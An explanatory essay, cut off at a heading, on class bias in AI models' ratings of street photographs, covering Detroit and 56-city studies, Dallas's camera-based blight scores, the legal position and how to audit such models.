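A numerical score can distinguish two streets that would both be labeled "neutral". It is also easy to check, because people can score the same photograph on the same scale. Bollen, Higton and Sands did this for street scenes in Detroit, comparing AI models with the city's residents and with Americans in general. Their main result was that the models matched average national opinion well but were significantly less accurate about the views of Detroit residents, according to *Detecting biases in GenAI models' perceptions of urban neighborhoods* (2026), a summary from the social science data archive ICPSR.

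### GPT-4o and the residents of Detroit

The researchers randomly selected 85 Mapillary images of Detroit and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 questions about them. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers asked each question 30 times per image. A national sample of 800 people rated three images each, and about 2,430 Detroit residents rated one each, so every image had about 28 ratings per question from each group.

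The residents took part through a city survey in the summer of 2024. The Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *W20 Questionnaire* (2024) asked them to give scores from 1 to 10 for:

- how wealthy the people living in the area were
- how disorderly the area was, from "very tidy and well-maintained" (1) to "very untidy and not well-maintained" (10)
- how safe they would feel walking there in daylight and after dark

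These raters had little in common with the online visitors who rated Place Pulse. According to the Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 20 Toplines* (2024), which weights answers to match the city's population, 75% were Black, 43% had a household income below $30,000 and 77% had lived in Detroit for more than 20 years.

GPT-4o came closest to the human ratings. The newer GPT-4.1 did worse. The table shows how GPT-4o's average scores for the images correlated with each group's.

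| Question | National sample | Detroit residents |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Safety, by day and at night | 0.80–0.83 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Disorder | 0.80–0.83 | 0.16 |

GPT-4o ranked the streets by wealth much as the national raters and the residents did. Its disorder scores accounted for at least 64% of the variation in the national ratings but less than 3% of the variation in the residents' ratings.

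Random noise is unlikely to explain all of that difference, since the same residents looking at the same images produced a correlation of 0.73 for wealth. The questionnaire may have contributed, because a 10 was the best score for wealth but the worst for disorder, and residents who missed the change would have made the disorder averages less reliable. Residents may also have a different idea of disorder. Someone who has lived in Detroit for decades might know that a neighbour mows the empty lot, or might see nothing unusual in a street that looks neglected to an outsider.

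Black Detroiters' ratings were closer to those of other Detroiters than to those of Black Americans nationally, so race doesn't explain the mismatch. The pattern suggests that living in Detroit matters, although both Detroit groups also took the same survey. Among the residents, GPT-4o agreed more closely with women than with men, especially about safety.

### Good ranking, wrong level

A model can rank streets correctly and still give every one the wrong score. In this invented example, people and two models rate three streets for safety.

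| | People | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littered lane | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Swept terrace | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Leafy avenue | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Model C scores every street one point lower than people do. Model D halves the differences between the streets by raising the scores of the lane and the terrace. Both have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, because correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount or when all the gaps between scores grow or shrink by the same factor. If a city treated every score below 5 as a warning, it would wrongly flag the terrace using Model C and miss the littered lane using Model D.

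Studies that report only correlations can't detect these errors. In *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment* (Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues, 2026), seven people rated the condition of 1,281 American buildings from 1 to 5. Llama 4 Scout's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human average, which matched the average for individual raters when each was compared with the other six. The model therefore ordered the buildings about as well as a typical person, but the correlation doesn't show whether its 3 meant the same as a person's 3. Yao and colleagues suggest using linear correlation to check the magnitude of the scores as well as their order, but Models C and D would pass that check too.

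Gemma 3 27B's rank correlation also varied with the form of its answer. It fell from 0.77 to 0.70 when Yao and colleagues had the model reply with a single number and no explanation, and was 0.78 when it replied with a single word, such as "good".

The Detroit study did check the level of the scores, testing for each image whether GPT-4o's average differed significantly from the human average. GPT-4o rated the area as poorer than the national sample did in 67% of images, and as poorer than residents did in 38%. It also gave lower daytime safety scores than the national sample in 39% of images, but higher night-time safety scores in 19%.

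The researchers then repeated the test, using a persona prompt to tell GPT-4o "you live in Detroit". The table compares the results from both versions with the residents' ratings.

| GPT-4o's score compared with residents' | Ordinary prompt | "You live in Detroit" |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 38% of images | 55% |
| Less safe by day | 11% | 38% |
| Safer by day | 18% | 2% |
| Less safe at night | 1% | 4% |
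| Safer at night | 52% | 16% |
| Disorder too high or too low | 67% | 64% |

The persona hardly changed the correlations, which stayed at about 0.6 for safety and 0.15 for disorder. It mainly made GPT-4o's scores more pessimistic, which corrected much of the error at night but increased the errors for wealth and daytime safety. The model may have drawn on Detroit's reputation, as language models seem to do when a prompt names a neighbourhood.

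The night-time result with the ordinary prompt is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o simply rates poor places as less safe. Detroit is poorer than the country as a whole, yet GPT-4o was more optimistic than residents about walking after dark for half of the images and more pessimistic for almost none. Residents know things that the photographs don't show. In the same survey, 69% said they had heard gunshots in their neighbourhood in the previous six months.

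GPT-4o's low wealth scores don't prove prejudice either. The researchers compared them with people's impressions rather than actual incomes, so the model could have been more accurate than the raters.

### "Safe" and "unsafe" in 56 cities

In a larger test, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca had four models each make two passes through 1,530 Place Pulse 2.0 photographs from 56 cities worldwide (*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, 2025, revised 2026). They told the models to classify each area as "Safe" or "Unsafe" from visible evidence and to justify the answer with three keywords.

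To get reliable human labels, the researchers kept only images with at least 22 safety votes. They split these at the median safety score, labelling the upper half safe and the lower half unsafe. In the table, the correlation is between the share of each city's scenes that a model labelled unsafe and the share that the human labels marked unsafe. The slope is the average rise in the model's share, in percentage points, for each one-point rise in the human share.

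| Model | Scenes called unsafe | Correlation across cities | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.70 | 0.53 |

All four models called far too few scenes unsafe, since 51% were unsafe according to the human labels. They still ranked the cities fairly well but, like Model D, understated the differences between cities.

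The 51% figure results from dividing the images at the median, so about half would have been labeled "unsafe" even if every street had looked perfectly safe to the crowd. The models weren't given this cutoff and judged each scene by their own standard. Calling 19% of scenes unsafe is a mistake by the study's definition, but it isn't necessarily a bad estimate of how many streets would worry a pedestrian.

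The models' shared mistakes support this reading. All four models called about 1,055 scenes safe, but about 370 of these had the human label "unsafe". Most of those 370 were only just below the median. All four called about 85 scenes unsafe, and almost all of these had the same human label.

The share of scenes rated unsafe also depends heavily on the model. When Beneduce and colleagues gave three sizes of LLaVA 1.6 the same prompt, the smallest rated 5.5% of scenes unsafe, the middle one 39.2% and the largest 14.9%. Switching from one version to another could therefore make a city's streets appear much more dangerous even if the streets had not changed.

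GPT-5.1 is the newest of the four models, but newer models have since replaced it. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to record housing attributes, but no published test of street-safety scores appears to include models released in late 2026.

### How a lenient model can still favour richer areas

A model that tends to rate streets as safe can still rate poorer areas as less safe than richer ones. Suppose people would call 30% of streets unsafe in a richer area and 70% in a poorer one, while a model rates 5% and 25% unsafe. The model rates fewer streets unsafe than people would in both areas, but its share is still five times as large in the poorer area. Whether that gap is fair depends on the condition and risk of those streets, not on the model's overall tendency to rate streets as safe.

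The slopes in the 56-city study show the same combination. If the crowd labelled 40 percentage points more scenes as unsafe in one city than in another, GPT-5.1's share was about 21 points higher on average, or roughly half the gap. The smaller gap could be an improvement if the crowd was prejudiced against poorer cities. However, the human shares are imprecise because some cities had only five images, and this kind of imprecision makes a slope look flatter than it is.

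GPT-5.1's F-score for finding safe scenes averaged 73.3 in the Global North, which here includes cities such as Tokyo and Singapore, and 50.6 in the Global South. The other three models had similar or larger gaps. Much of the gap comes from differences in how many scenes in each city had the label "safe", so it is weaker evidence than it appears that models understand poorer cities less well.

A program that answers "safe" to every photograph finds all the safe scenes, so its F-score depends only on how common those scenes are. The table compares this program with GPT-5.1.

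| City | Scenes labelled safe | F-score of always answering "safe" | F-score of GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 84% | 91 | 91 |
| Chicago | 66% | 80 | 83 |
| Cape Town | 38% | 56 | 67 |
| Santiago | 27% | 43 | 58 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 19% | 31 | 56 |

In Sydney, GPT-5.1's excellent F-score was no better than that of a program that always answers "safe". In Rio de Janeiro, its F-score was much lower but 25 points above the program's. The model therefore got more useful information from the Rio photographs than its F-score suggests.

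Beneduce and colleagues found further evidence that the models weren't failing specifically on the Global South. All four models misjudged the same scene in 24.2% of cases in the North and 24.4% in the South. But this comparison treats the crowd's labels as correct. Most of the people who rated the Place Pulse images were from the Global North, so if they were wary of unfamiliar or poor-looking streets in the South, the comparison would treat their prejudice as correct too.

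### What persona prompts change

Beneduce and colleagues also told the models to answer as people of different genders, ages and races, changing only the description of the observer. The table shows, for some of these personas, the percentage of scenes that each model called unsafe.

| Persona | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | LLaVA 1.6 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 5.5 |
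| Male | 24.5 | 23.7 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| Female | 46.5 | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.6 |
| Young | 29.5 | 26.6 | 43.1 | 21.6 |
| Middle-aged | 24.4 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 10.6 |
| Elderly | 41.3 | 33.7 | 43.0 | 8.9 |
| White | 21.3 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 7.2 |
| Black | 29.2 | 44.0 | 23.4 | 27.6 |
| Native American | 25.1 | 40.3 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Every model rated more scenes unsafe when given a female persona than when given a male one. When the two personas' ratings of an image differed, the female persona's responses mentioned isolation, poor lighting and the absence of pedestrians more often. Age had no consistent effect. The Native American persona raised the share of scenes rated unsafe in all four models. The Black persona raised it in three models but lowered it slightly in Gemini.

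The personas raised or lowered the models' scores but mostly kept the cities in the same order. For Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.1, city rankings with and without a persona had an average correlation of at least 0.90. A persona prompt is therefore unlikely to remove a model's preference for some places over others. It may just make the model more or less cautious everywhere.

Some of the effects look more like reactions to the wording than imitations of a person. LLaVA called 43.9% of scenes unsafe when prompted to answer as a Native American, but no more than 3.2% when the prompt also gave a gender and an age. In one case, it listed "Native American" and "Alaska Native" among the keywords meant to describe the street.

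Without a persona, the models' answers agreed most often with those of the male persona. In Detroit, however, GPT-4o's scores were closer to those of real women than to those of real men. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they show why similarity to a persona can't replace a comparison with people. Beneduce and colleagues had no human ratings broken down by group for their images, and they warn against treating personas as survey respondents.

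None of these personas included an income and, as in the sentiment experiments, only the observer changed, so the results don't show whether a model rates a street worse because its residents are poor.

### When upkeep and greenery stand for safety

The keywords suggest how wealth could affect a safety score. All four models used similar words to justify "safe", and "well-maintained", "residential", "trees", "clean" and "quiet" were among the most common. GPT-5.1's words for "unsafe" fell into three overlapping groups: decay ("dilapidated", "barred windows"), a lack of people or light ("no pedestrians", "poor lighting") and isolation ("overgrown", "industrial area").

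Most of these words describe things a pedestrian might reasonably care about. A dark, empty alley feels unsafe in a rich area too. But repainted façades, new roofs, tended gardens, street trees and good pavements all cost money. Upkeep also affects how plants are judged, since "trees" or "greenery" appeared among the common reasons for "safe" and "overgrown" among those for "unsafe". A model that treats these features as signs of safety will rate places that can pay for them as safer, even if it never estimates the residents' income.

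Researchers sometimes build the connection between upkeep and safety into the task. For *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models*, 50 volunteers compared street views of Chengdu to create human scores for testing GPT-4o and other models. Before the vote, the researchers gave the volunteers a list that classed well-kept greenery, clean pavements in good repair and well-maintained street decorations as safe, and damaged buildings and piles of rubbish as dangerous. A model that agrees with these volunteers is therefore matching a definition of safety that includes upkeep.

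The building scale used by Yao and colleagues rates physical condition rather than safety, but money can still raise the score. A sound, well-maintained building that needs no immediate repairs gets a 4. For a 5, it must look recently renovated, with new paint and a roof in very good condition. The residents of the swept terrace could keep their houses in perfect order and still miss the last point because they can't afford to renovate. The Detroit questionnaire has a similar problem because its disorder scale combines tidiness with maintenance. Residents can often tidy up themselves, but they may need to hire a builder for repairs.

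The keywords don't prove that upkeep caused the safety judgements. A model may produce an answer for other reasons and then generate a plausible justification. Some keywords couldn't have come from the photograph. One of LLaVA's most common reasons for calling a scene safe was "low crime rate", which may be an assumption about the kind of area shown.

Neither the Detroit study nor the 56-city study reports scores by neighbourhood income, so neither can separate a reaction to upkeep from a reaction to class. The closest evidence on safety scores comes from Nguyen and Lin's text-only experiment, which adjusted for income and crime but measured an ethnic gap. In Los Angeles, GPT-4o-mini scored a mainly Hispanic neighbourhood lower by about as much as the gap that crime alone produced between its scores for the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods.

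The Detroit data could support a more direct test, because residents and GPT-4o scored the same streets for wealth, disorder and safety. A researcher could select streets that residents consider equally tidy and check whether GPT-4o gives lower safety scores to those that look poorer. With only 85 images from one city, the test could detect only a fairly large difference in scores.

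## What happens when inspectors, planners and police use the scores

GPT-4o's low scores had no consequences for the streets in the Detroit study, but in Dallas, Texas, a similar judgement can lead to a letter from the city and eventually a fine. Since April 2026, refuse trucks there have carried cameras that photograph homes, and software gives a "blight score" to each home with a suspected breach of the city's property rules. Most public information about the system comes from city documents and from NBC 5, a local television station that obtained the city's records.

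### From camera to notice in Dallas

Dallas first ran a pilot, which found nearly 3,000 violations in a few days, according to People Newspapers' *AI Trash Trucks Spill the Dirt on City Code Violations*. In December 2025 the city council approved a three-year contract with City Detect, at a cost of about $2.6 million according to the City of Dallas press release *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025). City Detect also works for at least sixteen other American cities.

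Popular AI (2026), in *Dallas AI blight score*, a newsletter article based largely on contract records and council briefings, traces the process from the camera to the citation:

1. A truck collecting brush and bulky waste passes the house on its normal route. Fifty trucks carry two cameras each, one facing each side of the street. The city expects them to cover all of Dallas about every 30 days.
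2. Software checks the photographs for conditions the city has chosen, such as debris, graffiti and structural damage.
3. The software labels each suspected violation and gives the property a score from 1 (least severe) to 4 (most severe).
4. City staff view the flagged properties in an online portal, where they can sort them by severity, location and type of problem.
5. Staff send a courtesy notice, take other action or leave the matter alone.
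6. If the problem remains, an inspector may visit and issue a citation.

The figures changed quickly in September 2026. The later ones come from *Dallas AI Cameras Trigger Code Citations And Concerns* (Grace L., 2026), which draws on NBC 5's reporting and a memo by City Manager Kimberly Bizor Tolbert.

| Stage | Early September | Later in September |
|---|---|---|
| Properties flagged | More than 21,000 | No newer figure |
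| Courtesy notices | About 1,800 | About 3,700 |
| Enforcement cases | No figure | About 300 |
| Citations | No figure | 57, at 34 properties |

Dallas aimed to send about 5,200 notices a year, according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations*. The city had sent about 70% of that number within months of starting.

Tolbert wrote that a courtesy notice "is not a warning or a violation", and the city's code department says owners don't have to do anything in response. But one letter that NBC 5 reviewed listed "violations identified", asked the owner to correct them promptly and mentioned a possible citation. The City of Dallas' *Civil Citations About and Paying* explains that the city may sue to have a property brought up to standard and seek penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each violation.

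Dallas does not issue citations automatically, but the scores influence which homes get attention. City officials told NBC 5 that reviewers use them to decide which photographs to examine, according to Jalopnik's *Dallas Installed AI Cameras On Its Garbage Trucks That Photograph Every House*. At a council briefing in August 2025, officials discussed concentrating staff on properties that score 3 or 4 and perhaps sending educational notices to those that score 1 or 2. Popular AI points out that although a person may make the final decision in every case, the software determines which cases that person sees first.

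It isn't clear whether the Dallas software is a multimodal model. The city's press release called it "computer vision technology", which can also mean a simpler program that detects a fixed list of objects. Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, a September 2026 article by the former mayor Stephen Goldsmith, calls it "vision language technology", which suggests a model that combines images and text. In Route Fifty's *Why cities are turning to AI for property assessments* (2025), City Detect's chief executive, Gavin Baum-Blake, described a team that builds models around the problems each city wants to prioritise. None of these accounts names a model. The tests of CLIP and GPT-4o are therefore a reason to check the Dallas system for class bias, but not evidence that it has any.

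### The case for scanning every street

Before it used cameras, Dallas relied mainly on complaints to find violations. According to a podcast by Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme on city government, complaint-based systems can miss problems in lower-income neighbourhoods. Residents may not have time to call, or may have stopped expecting an answer. A camera truck photographs their street whether or not anyone complains, so it could help them by detecting problems such as repeated tyre dumping.

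Goldsmith's article also reports the city's response to the fear of fines. Brita Andercheck, the chief data officer of Dallas, says about 80% of owners fix a problem after receiving a letter. On this view, the cameras are meant to find problems early and get them repaired, with citations reserved for owners who don't respond. City Detect says it earns nothing per citation. The city also says the training images covered different neighbourhoods, building styles, seasons and weather, to reduce biased detections.

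Varied training data might help, but it doesn't establish that the software is equally accurate everywhere. Even if the data includes plenty of cheap houses, the people who labelled it may still have marked faded paint as damage. Comparing the software's error rates across different kinds of neighbourhood would settle the question.

The 80% figure also combines repairs of very different cost. An owner can cut long grass in an afternoon, but fixing a sagging porch may cost thousands of dollars. In Huntsville, Alabama, which was considering the same supplier's cameras in July 2025, vegetation accounted for about 3,600 of 8,500 citations in 2024, according to Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025). The average response to letters could therefore be high even if most owners with expensive problems can't comply.

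Some flags also seem trivial. *Garbage Trucks Now Have AI Cameras To Score Your House* (Collins, 2026) describes a Dallas property broker, Ty Williams, who received a notice about "chimney paint". The chimney looked slightly discoloured with age, and the software had given the house a score of 2. This isn't necessarily a software error, because the city decides what counts as a violation, but the rule costs money to follow and has little to do with danger or dumping.

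Gizmodo's *Big Brother on Wheels* reports that Chad West, a city council member, warned that the programme could become "a tax on the poor". West proposed ending its funding, then set the proposal aside after saying that the city manager had agreed to a hearing in December 2026. Owners can question a courtesy notice and get a formal hearing if they receive a civil citation. Popular AI found it much less clear whether owners have a right to see the photograph and the score, or to challenge the software's classification before enforcement goes further.

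Cleveland, Ohio, began working with the same supplier, City Detect, in August 2025 and by December had put two cameras on a single city car. By May 2026 the car had surveyed about 158,000 parcels. Elizabeth Crowe, the city's chief innovation and technology officer, said this would previously have taken 40 officers six months.

| | Dallas | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 50 refuse trucks | One city car |
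| Coverage | The whole city about every 30 days | A citywide survey of about 158,000 parcels |
| Main uses | Finding violations, planning refuse collection | Finding violations, checking inspectors' notes, reviewing dumped tyres |
| Human role | Staff review flags before any notice | Staff review pictures before an inspector visits |

Cleveland has some 18,000 vacant lots. A flag on one of them may lead to a clean-up crew rather than a bill for a struggling homeowner, though the city can also bill the lot's owner for cutting the grass. Neither city appears to have published the software's error rates by neighbourhood income.

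### More flags in poorer areas

NBC 5 mapped the Dallas detections and found the largest concentrations in the south of the city, where incomes are lower. Collins noted that the median household income in 75216, one of the most heavily flagged zip codes, is about $41,000, compared with $70,500 for Dallas as a whole and more than $180,000 in some northern areas.

The map shows this raw gap but not its cause. A zip code with more houses will have more flags even if every house has the same chance of getting one. Southern Dallas may also have more violations, since owners with less money often put off repairs. The software could also wrongly flag more clean homes there. To tell these explanations apart, the city would need to know, for each area, how many homes were scanned and what share of the flags were correct.

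The citations follow a similar pattern. NBC 5 found that they fell disproportionately on owners who may be unable to afford repairs (Corning, 2026, *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*). Staff had checked these cases, so software errors are less likely to explain this pattern than the one in the raw flags. But the citations covered only 34 properties, which staff had chosen from a list that the software helped to order.

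### How review can make a false record

This ordering can distort a city's records even if staff never punish an innocent owner. In a hypothetical city, two districts each have 1,000 homes, and 100 homes in each have one real violation. The software finds real violations equally well in both districts, but it wrongly flags three times as many homes without violations in the poorer one.

| | Richer district | Poorer district |
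|---|---|---|
| Homes with a violation | 100 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Clean homes wrongly flagged | 36 of 900 (4%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| Total flags | 116 | 188 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 43% |

Staff have time to review only 188 of the 304 flags. Suppose the software also gives higher scores in the poorer district, because it treats cheap materials and old paint as signs of severe neglect. Staff start with the highest scores, so they spend all their time on the poorer district's 188 flags. They correctly dismiss the 108 false ones and record 80 violations there, but they record none in the richer district because nobody reviews its flags.

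Each district had 100 violations, but anyone who read only the record would conclude that the poorer one had 80 and the richer one had none. The next table compares this way of choosing which 188 flags to review with two others.

| Order of review | Found in richer district | Found in poorer district | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Random order | About 49 | About 49 | About 99 |
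| Richer district first | 80 | About 31 | About 111 |

Inspectors find the fewest violations when they follow the scores. If they reviewed flags at random, they would find about 19 more and record the same number in each district. They would find the most by starting with the richer district, because more of its flags are correct, but the record would then overstate that district's share of violations instead of the poorer district's.

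The false record can then influence later inspections. If the city divides next year's 100 extra inspections according to the violations on record, all 100 go to the poorer district. Honest inspectors will find more violations there, because 20 of the original 100 went undetected and new ones will have appeared. The richer district still has none on record, which seems to confirm that the city sent its inspectors to the right place. Mushkani's warning about predictive policing, described earlier, concerns the same kind of feedback loop.

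The loop could also affect the software itself. Before the launch, city staff told the Dallas council that City Detect could keep the city's images to train its models. If a company retrained its software on violations that staff had confirmed, every new example of a violation in the invented city would come from the poorer district. The software could then associate violations even more closely with the look of that district's houses.

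Monthly scans give the software more chances to make mistakes. If the errors in the example were independent from one scan to the next, the software would falsely flag 39% of clean homes in the richer district and 78% in the poorer one at least once in 12 scans. Real errors would probably recur at the same homes, and so affect fewer of them, because a discoloured chimney looks much the same every month.

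Real scores from the two districts would overlap, so the record would rarely be as lopsided as 80 to zero. The same distortion could still occur in Dallas, because the city has far more flags than notices. Andercheck's team asked how the city would ever have enough officers to examine all the flags. The September totals don't separate flags that staff rejected from flags that nobody had opened.

### Investment or clearance

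Planners could use the same scores to help a street or to justify giving up on it. Howell and colleagues propose using GPT-4o's poverty estimates to direct repairs, and they call multimodal models "policy-grade instruments" for measuring neighbourhoods, but they do not describe a city using them.

The effect of a biased score depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose a fair safety score for the swept terrace would be 6 out of 10, but a model gives it 4 because the houses look cheap. If the city plants trees and improves lighting on every street below 5, the terrace gains from the error. If the city reserves its renovation grants for streets above 5, because it believes money does more good in places with better prospects, the terrace loses its grant.

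When money is limited, an error that brings street lights to a swept terrace might leave none for a littered lane that needs them more. A score that is too favourable can also do harm. GPT-4o rated walking after dark more favourably than Detroit's residents did, so a city that used its scores to place street lights could miss streets where people are afraid to walk.

Fixed thresholds are another risk, because GPT-4o's poverty estimates for Phoenix were far too low. The redlined neighbourhoods had an average estimate of 20%. A programme for the poorest tenth of areas could still reach them, but one for areas with more than 40% poverty would miss a neighbourhood with that estimate.

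Some Dallas residents fear that stricter enforcement threatens the Bottom, a historic neighbourhood that began as a settlement of formerly enslaved people, known as a Freedmen's Town. Officials deny that the programme is meant to harm the neighbourhood, and no published account links a blight score to the clearance of a neighbourhood.

American cities once used findings of blight to justify demolishing whole districts. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the Supreme Court allowed Washington, D.C., to take a department store that wasn't slum housing because it stood in an area planners had judged blighted. About 97% of the people in that area were Black. A blight score applies to one property, but planners could average the scores across a district and present the result as evidence for redevelopment. That average would include the false flags and the penalties for old paint.

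### Patrols and places that look unsafe

Police might want street scores because, if unsafe-looking streets had more crime, officers could use photographs to decide where to patrol, including in places where few people report offences. Goldsmith begins his case for the Dallas and Cleveland cameras with James Q. Wilson and George Kelling's "broken windows" argument that one unrepaired window leads to more damage because it shows that nobody cares. But he applies the argument to repairs and cleaning, not to patrols.

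In Stockholm, Abraham and colleagues found that the streets that looked unsafe often did not have the most recorded crime. If police there assigned theft patrols to the lowest-scoring streets, they would send officers to Husby and Akalla and away from many of the places in the centre where people reported thefts.

The extra officers would also record more offences in the north, with the same result as in the inspection example. If crime figures there are too low because residents report less, that is a reason to collect better data, for example by surveying victims, before trusting a score based on photographs.

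Police could instead use the scores to find places where residents are afraid, regardless of the crime rate. The scores are a weak guide to fear as well, since Kang and colleagues found little connection between Stockholm's image scores and how safe residents felt.

The early Place Pulse ratings of New York showed that appearance is related to danger in some places, but the multimodal models in *CityLens* predicted violent crime poorly from visible features. None of these studies tested whether patrols guided by images reduce crime.

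*AI and Policing*, a 2024 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, discusses how AI could analyse large amounts of data to help police anticipate crime and decide where to send officers. It also warns that biased data can lead to discrimination. Such forecasts usually rely on crime records rather than the look of a street. No public account appears to describe a police force using a multimodal model's street scores to plan patrols.

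City Detect says its cameras in Dallas blur faces and number plates and don't connect to any law-enforcement database. The city separately has 321 cameras from another company, Flock, that read number plates and help police trace suspects. The reports on the blight scores describe only property inspection and refuse collection, though critics often discuss the two systems together.

### What the law covers

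Most of the relevant laws protect people, but a street score describes a place, a difference that matters most in the European Union. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Under the European Commission's guidelines, predictions about places generally fall outside this ban. The ban could still apply if police added a street's score to a resident's profile and used that profile alone to predict an offence.

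The Act also lists high-risk uses, which carry duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The police uses on the list mainly concern suspects, offenders, victims and evidence, so a map of unsafe-looking streets would usually fall outside it. The list also includes deciding whether a person qualifies for public benefits and assessing a person's creditworthiness. A bank that used street scores in its lending decisions could therefore face stricter rules than a police force that used them to plan patrols. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

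US law gives little protection against discrimination based on income. The Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but not poverty. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to give poorer residents the special constitutional protection that applies to race. Some states and cities ban discrimination by "source of income", but these bans mainly protect tenants who pay with housing vouchers or benefits, and don't stop a city from treating a neighbourhood worse because its residents earn little.

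A challenge would therefore have to rely on the overlap between income and race. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, in a case about where Texas placed subsidised housing in the Dallas area. Besides showing a statistical gap, the claimant must identify a policy that caused it, and the city can defend a policy that serves a valid purpose. A map with more flags in Southern Dallas wouldn't meet that standard without evidence that the software or the order of review had caused a racial disparity in housing.

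Disparate-impact claims have been used to challenge property inspections before. Landlords in St Paul, Minnesota, argued that aggressive enforcement of the housing code reduced the supply of cheap rented homes and so harmed Black tenants disproportionately. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed in 2010, but the parties ended the case before the Supreme Court could rule. When the Supreme Court set out new safeguards for such claims in a 2015 case, it noted that the appeals court had not applied them.

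The federal government has also become less willing to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and that December the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step removed the right to sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court based that right on the statute. But private claimants who sue under the civil-rights law on federal funding have had to prove intentional discrimination since 2001.

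Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, also requires intent. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and it specifies that disparate impact alone doesn't prove that intent. Its definition of a protected class includes race, national origin and disability, but not income. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

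The Act also restricts "social scoring" by government bodies, but this rule covers scores for people or groups based on their behaviour or personal characteristics. A blight score rates a property, so the rule probably doesn't apply. An owner in Southern Dallas who thinks the software marked down a house for looking poor therefore has no obvious claim on that ground alone, but could still argue at the ordinary hearing for a civil citation that the house doesn't break the code.

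## How to audit a model for this bias

An owner in Southern Dallas can dispute a single notice, but only an audit can show whether the software treats poorer areas differently. The procedure is much the same for a blight score, a safety score or a sentiment label. The auditor must be able to run photographs through the model and know roughly what people in each area earn.

### Start with the decision

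The auditor first writes down what the score is for and which of the standards described earlier it should meet. A score used to find neglected houses should match visible conditions, one used in a walking app should match measured risk, and one used to plan street lights where people are afraid should match residents' opinions.

The auditor should choose a standard and a definition of a poor area before seeing any results. There are several options for each, so someone who chooses afterwards can usually find one combination that makes the model look fair and another that makes it look biased.

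The decision also determines which errors matter. If a city inspects only streets that score below 5, lowering a street's score from 9 to 8 has no effect, but lowering it from 5.5 to 4.5 leads to an inspection.

### Choose the photographs

The sample should cover the full range of incomes within each city. *CityLens* found noticeable differences in accuracy between cities in a preliminary bias audit. If most of the poor streets came from one city and most of the rich ones from another, the auditor couldn't tell whether the model was reacting to poverty or to unfamiliar buildings. One solution is to sort each city's neighbourhoods into five income bands and draw the same number from each.

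Tidy streets in poor areas and littered streets in rich ones are especially useful, because they let the auditor separate the effect of class from the effect of upkeep. A random sample may contain few of them, so the auditor can add more. The auditor should leave these added streets out when calculating the raw gap, which describes the city as it is.

Images of rich and poor areas may also differ in age. For *Street View for Whom?* (2025), Wang, Jian and colleagues found the date of Google's latest image at points across four American cities. They then averaged the images' ages within small census areas and correlated those averages with census data.

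| City | Areas | Areas with older images tended to have |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 537 | Higher incomes (0.276), higher home values (0.344), fewer non-white residents (−0.282) |
| Chicago | 2,142 | Higher incomes and home values |
| Atlanta | 425 | More single-family homes (0.230), lower population density (−0.281) |
| Detroit | 622 | Higher population density (0.175), newer buildings (0.154) |

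Income was almost unrelated to image age in Detroit, and even in Seattle it explained only about 8% of the variation. In an analysis that pooled the four cities and included the other census factors, income was no longer significant, although the other factors were. Google may simply update dense, walkable districts more often, and in some cities those districts are poorer.

Wang and colleagues note that research in Latin America found a different pattern. They also cite an earlier study of five US cities in which disadvantaged neighbourhoods had the outdated images. An auditor therefore has to check the image dates in each city and can't assume that rich or poor areas have the older pictures.

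The auditor should record each image's date, season, resolution and lighting, along with any large obstructions. An old photograph may show a street before its shops closed or the council repaired it, so comparing it with a recent photograph of another street mixes changes over time with differences in income. An old photograph is also a poor match for this year's crime figures. Season matters because bare winter trees can make a street look less green.

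Passing traffic and pedestrians also cause chance differences. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses image editing to study how they affect people's impressions of a street. The auditor can record the number of cars to account for traffic, but should record their age and price separately, because those are class cues.

### Fix the prompts and count the missing answers

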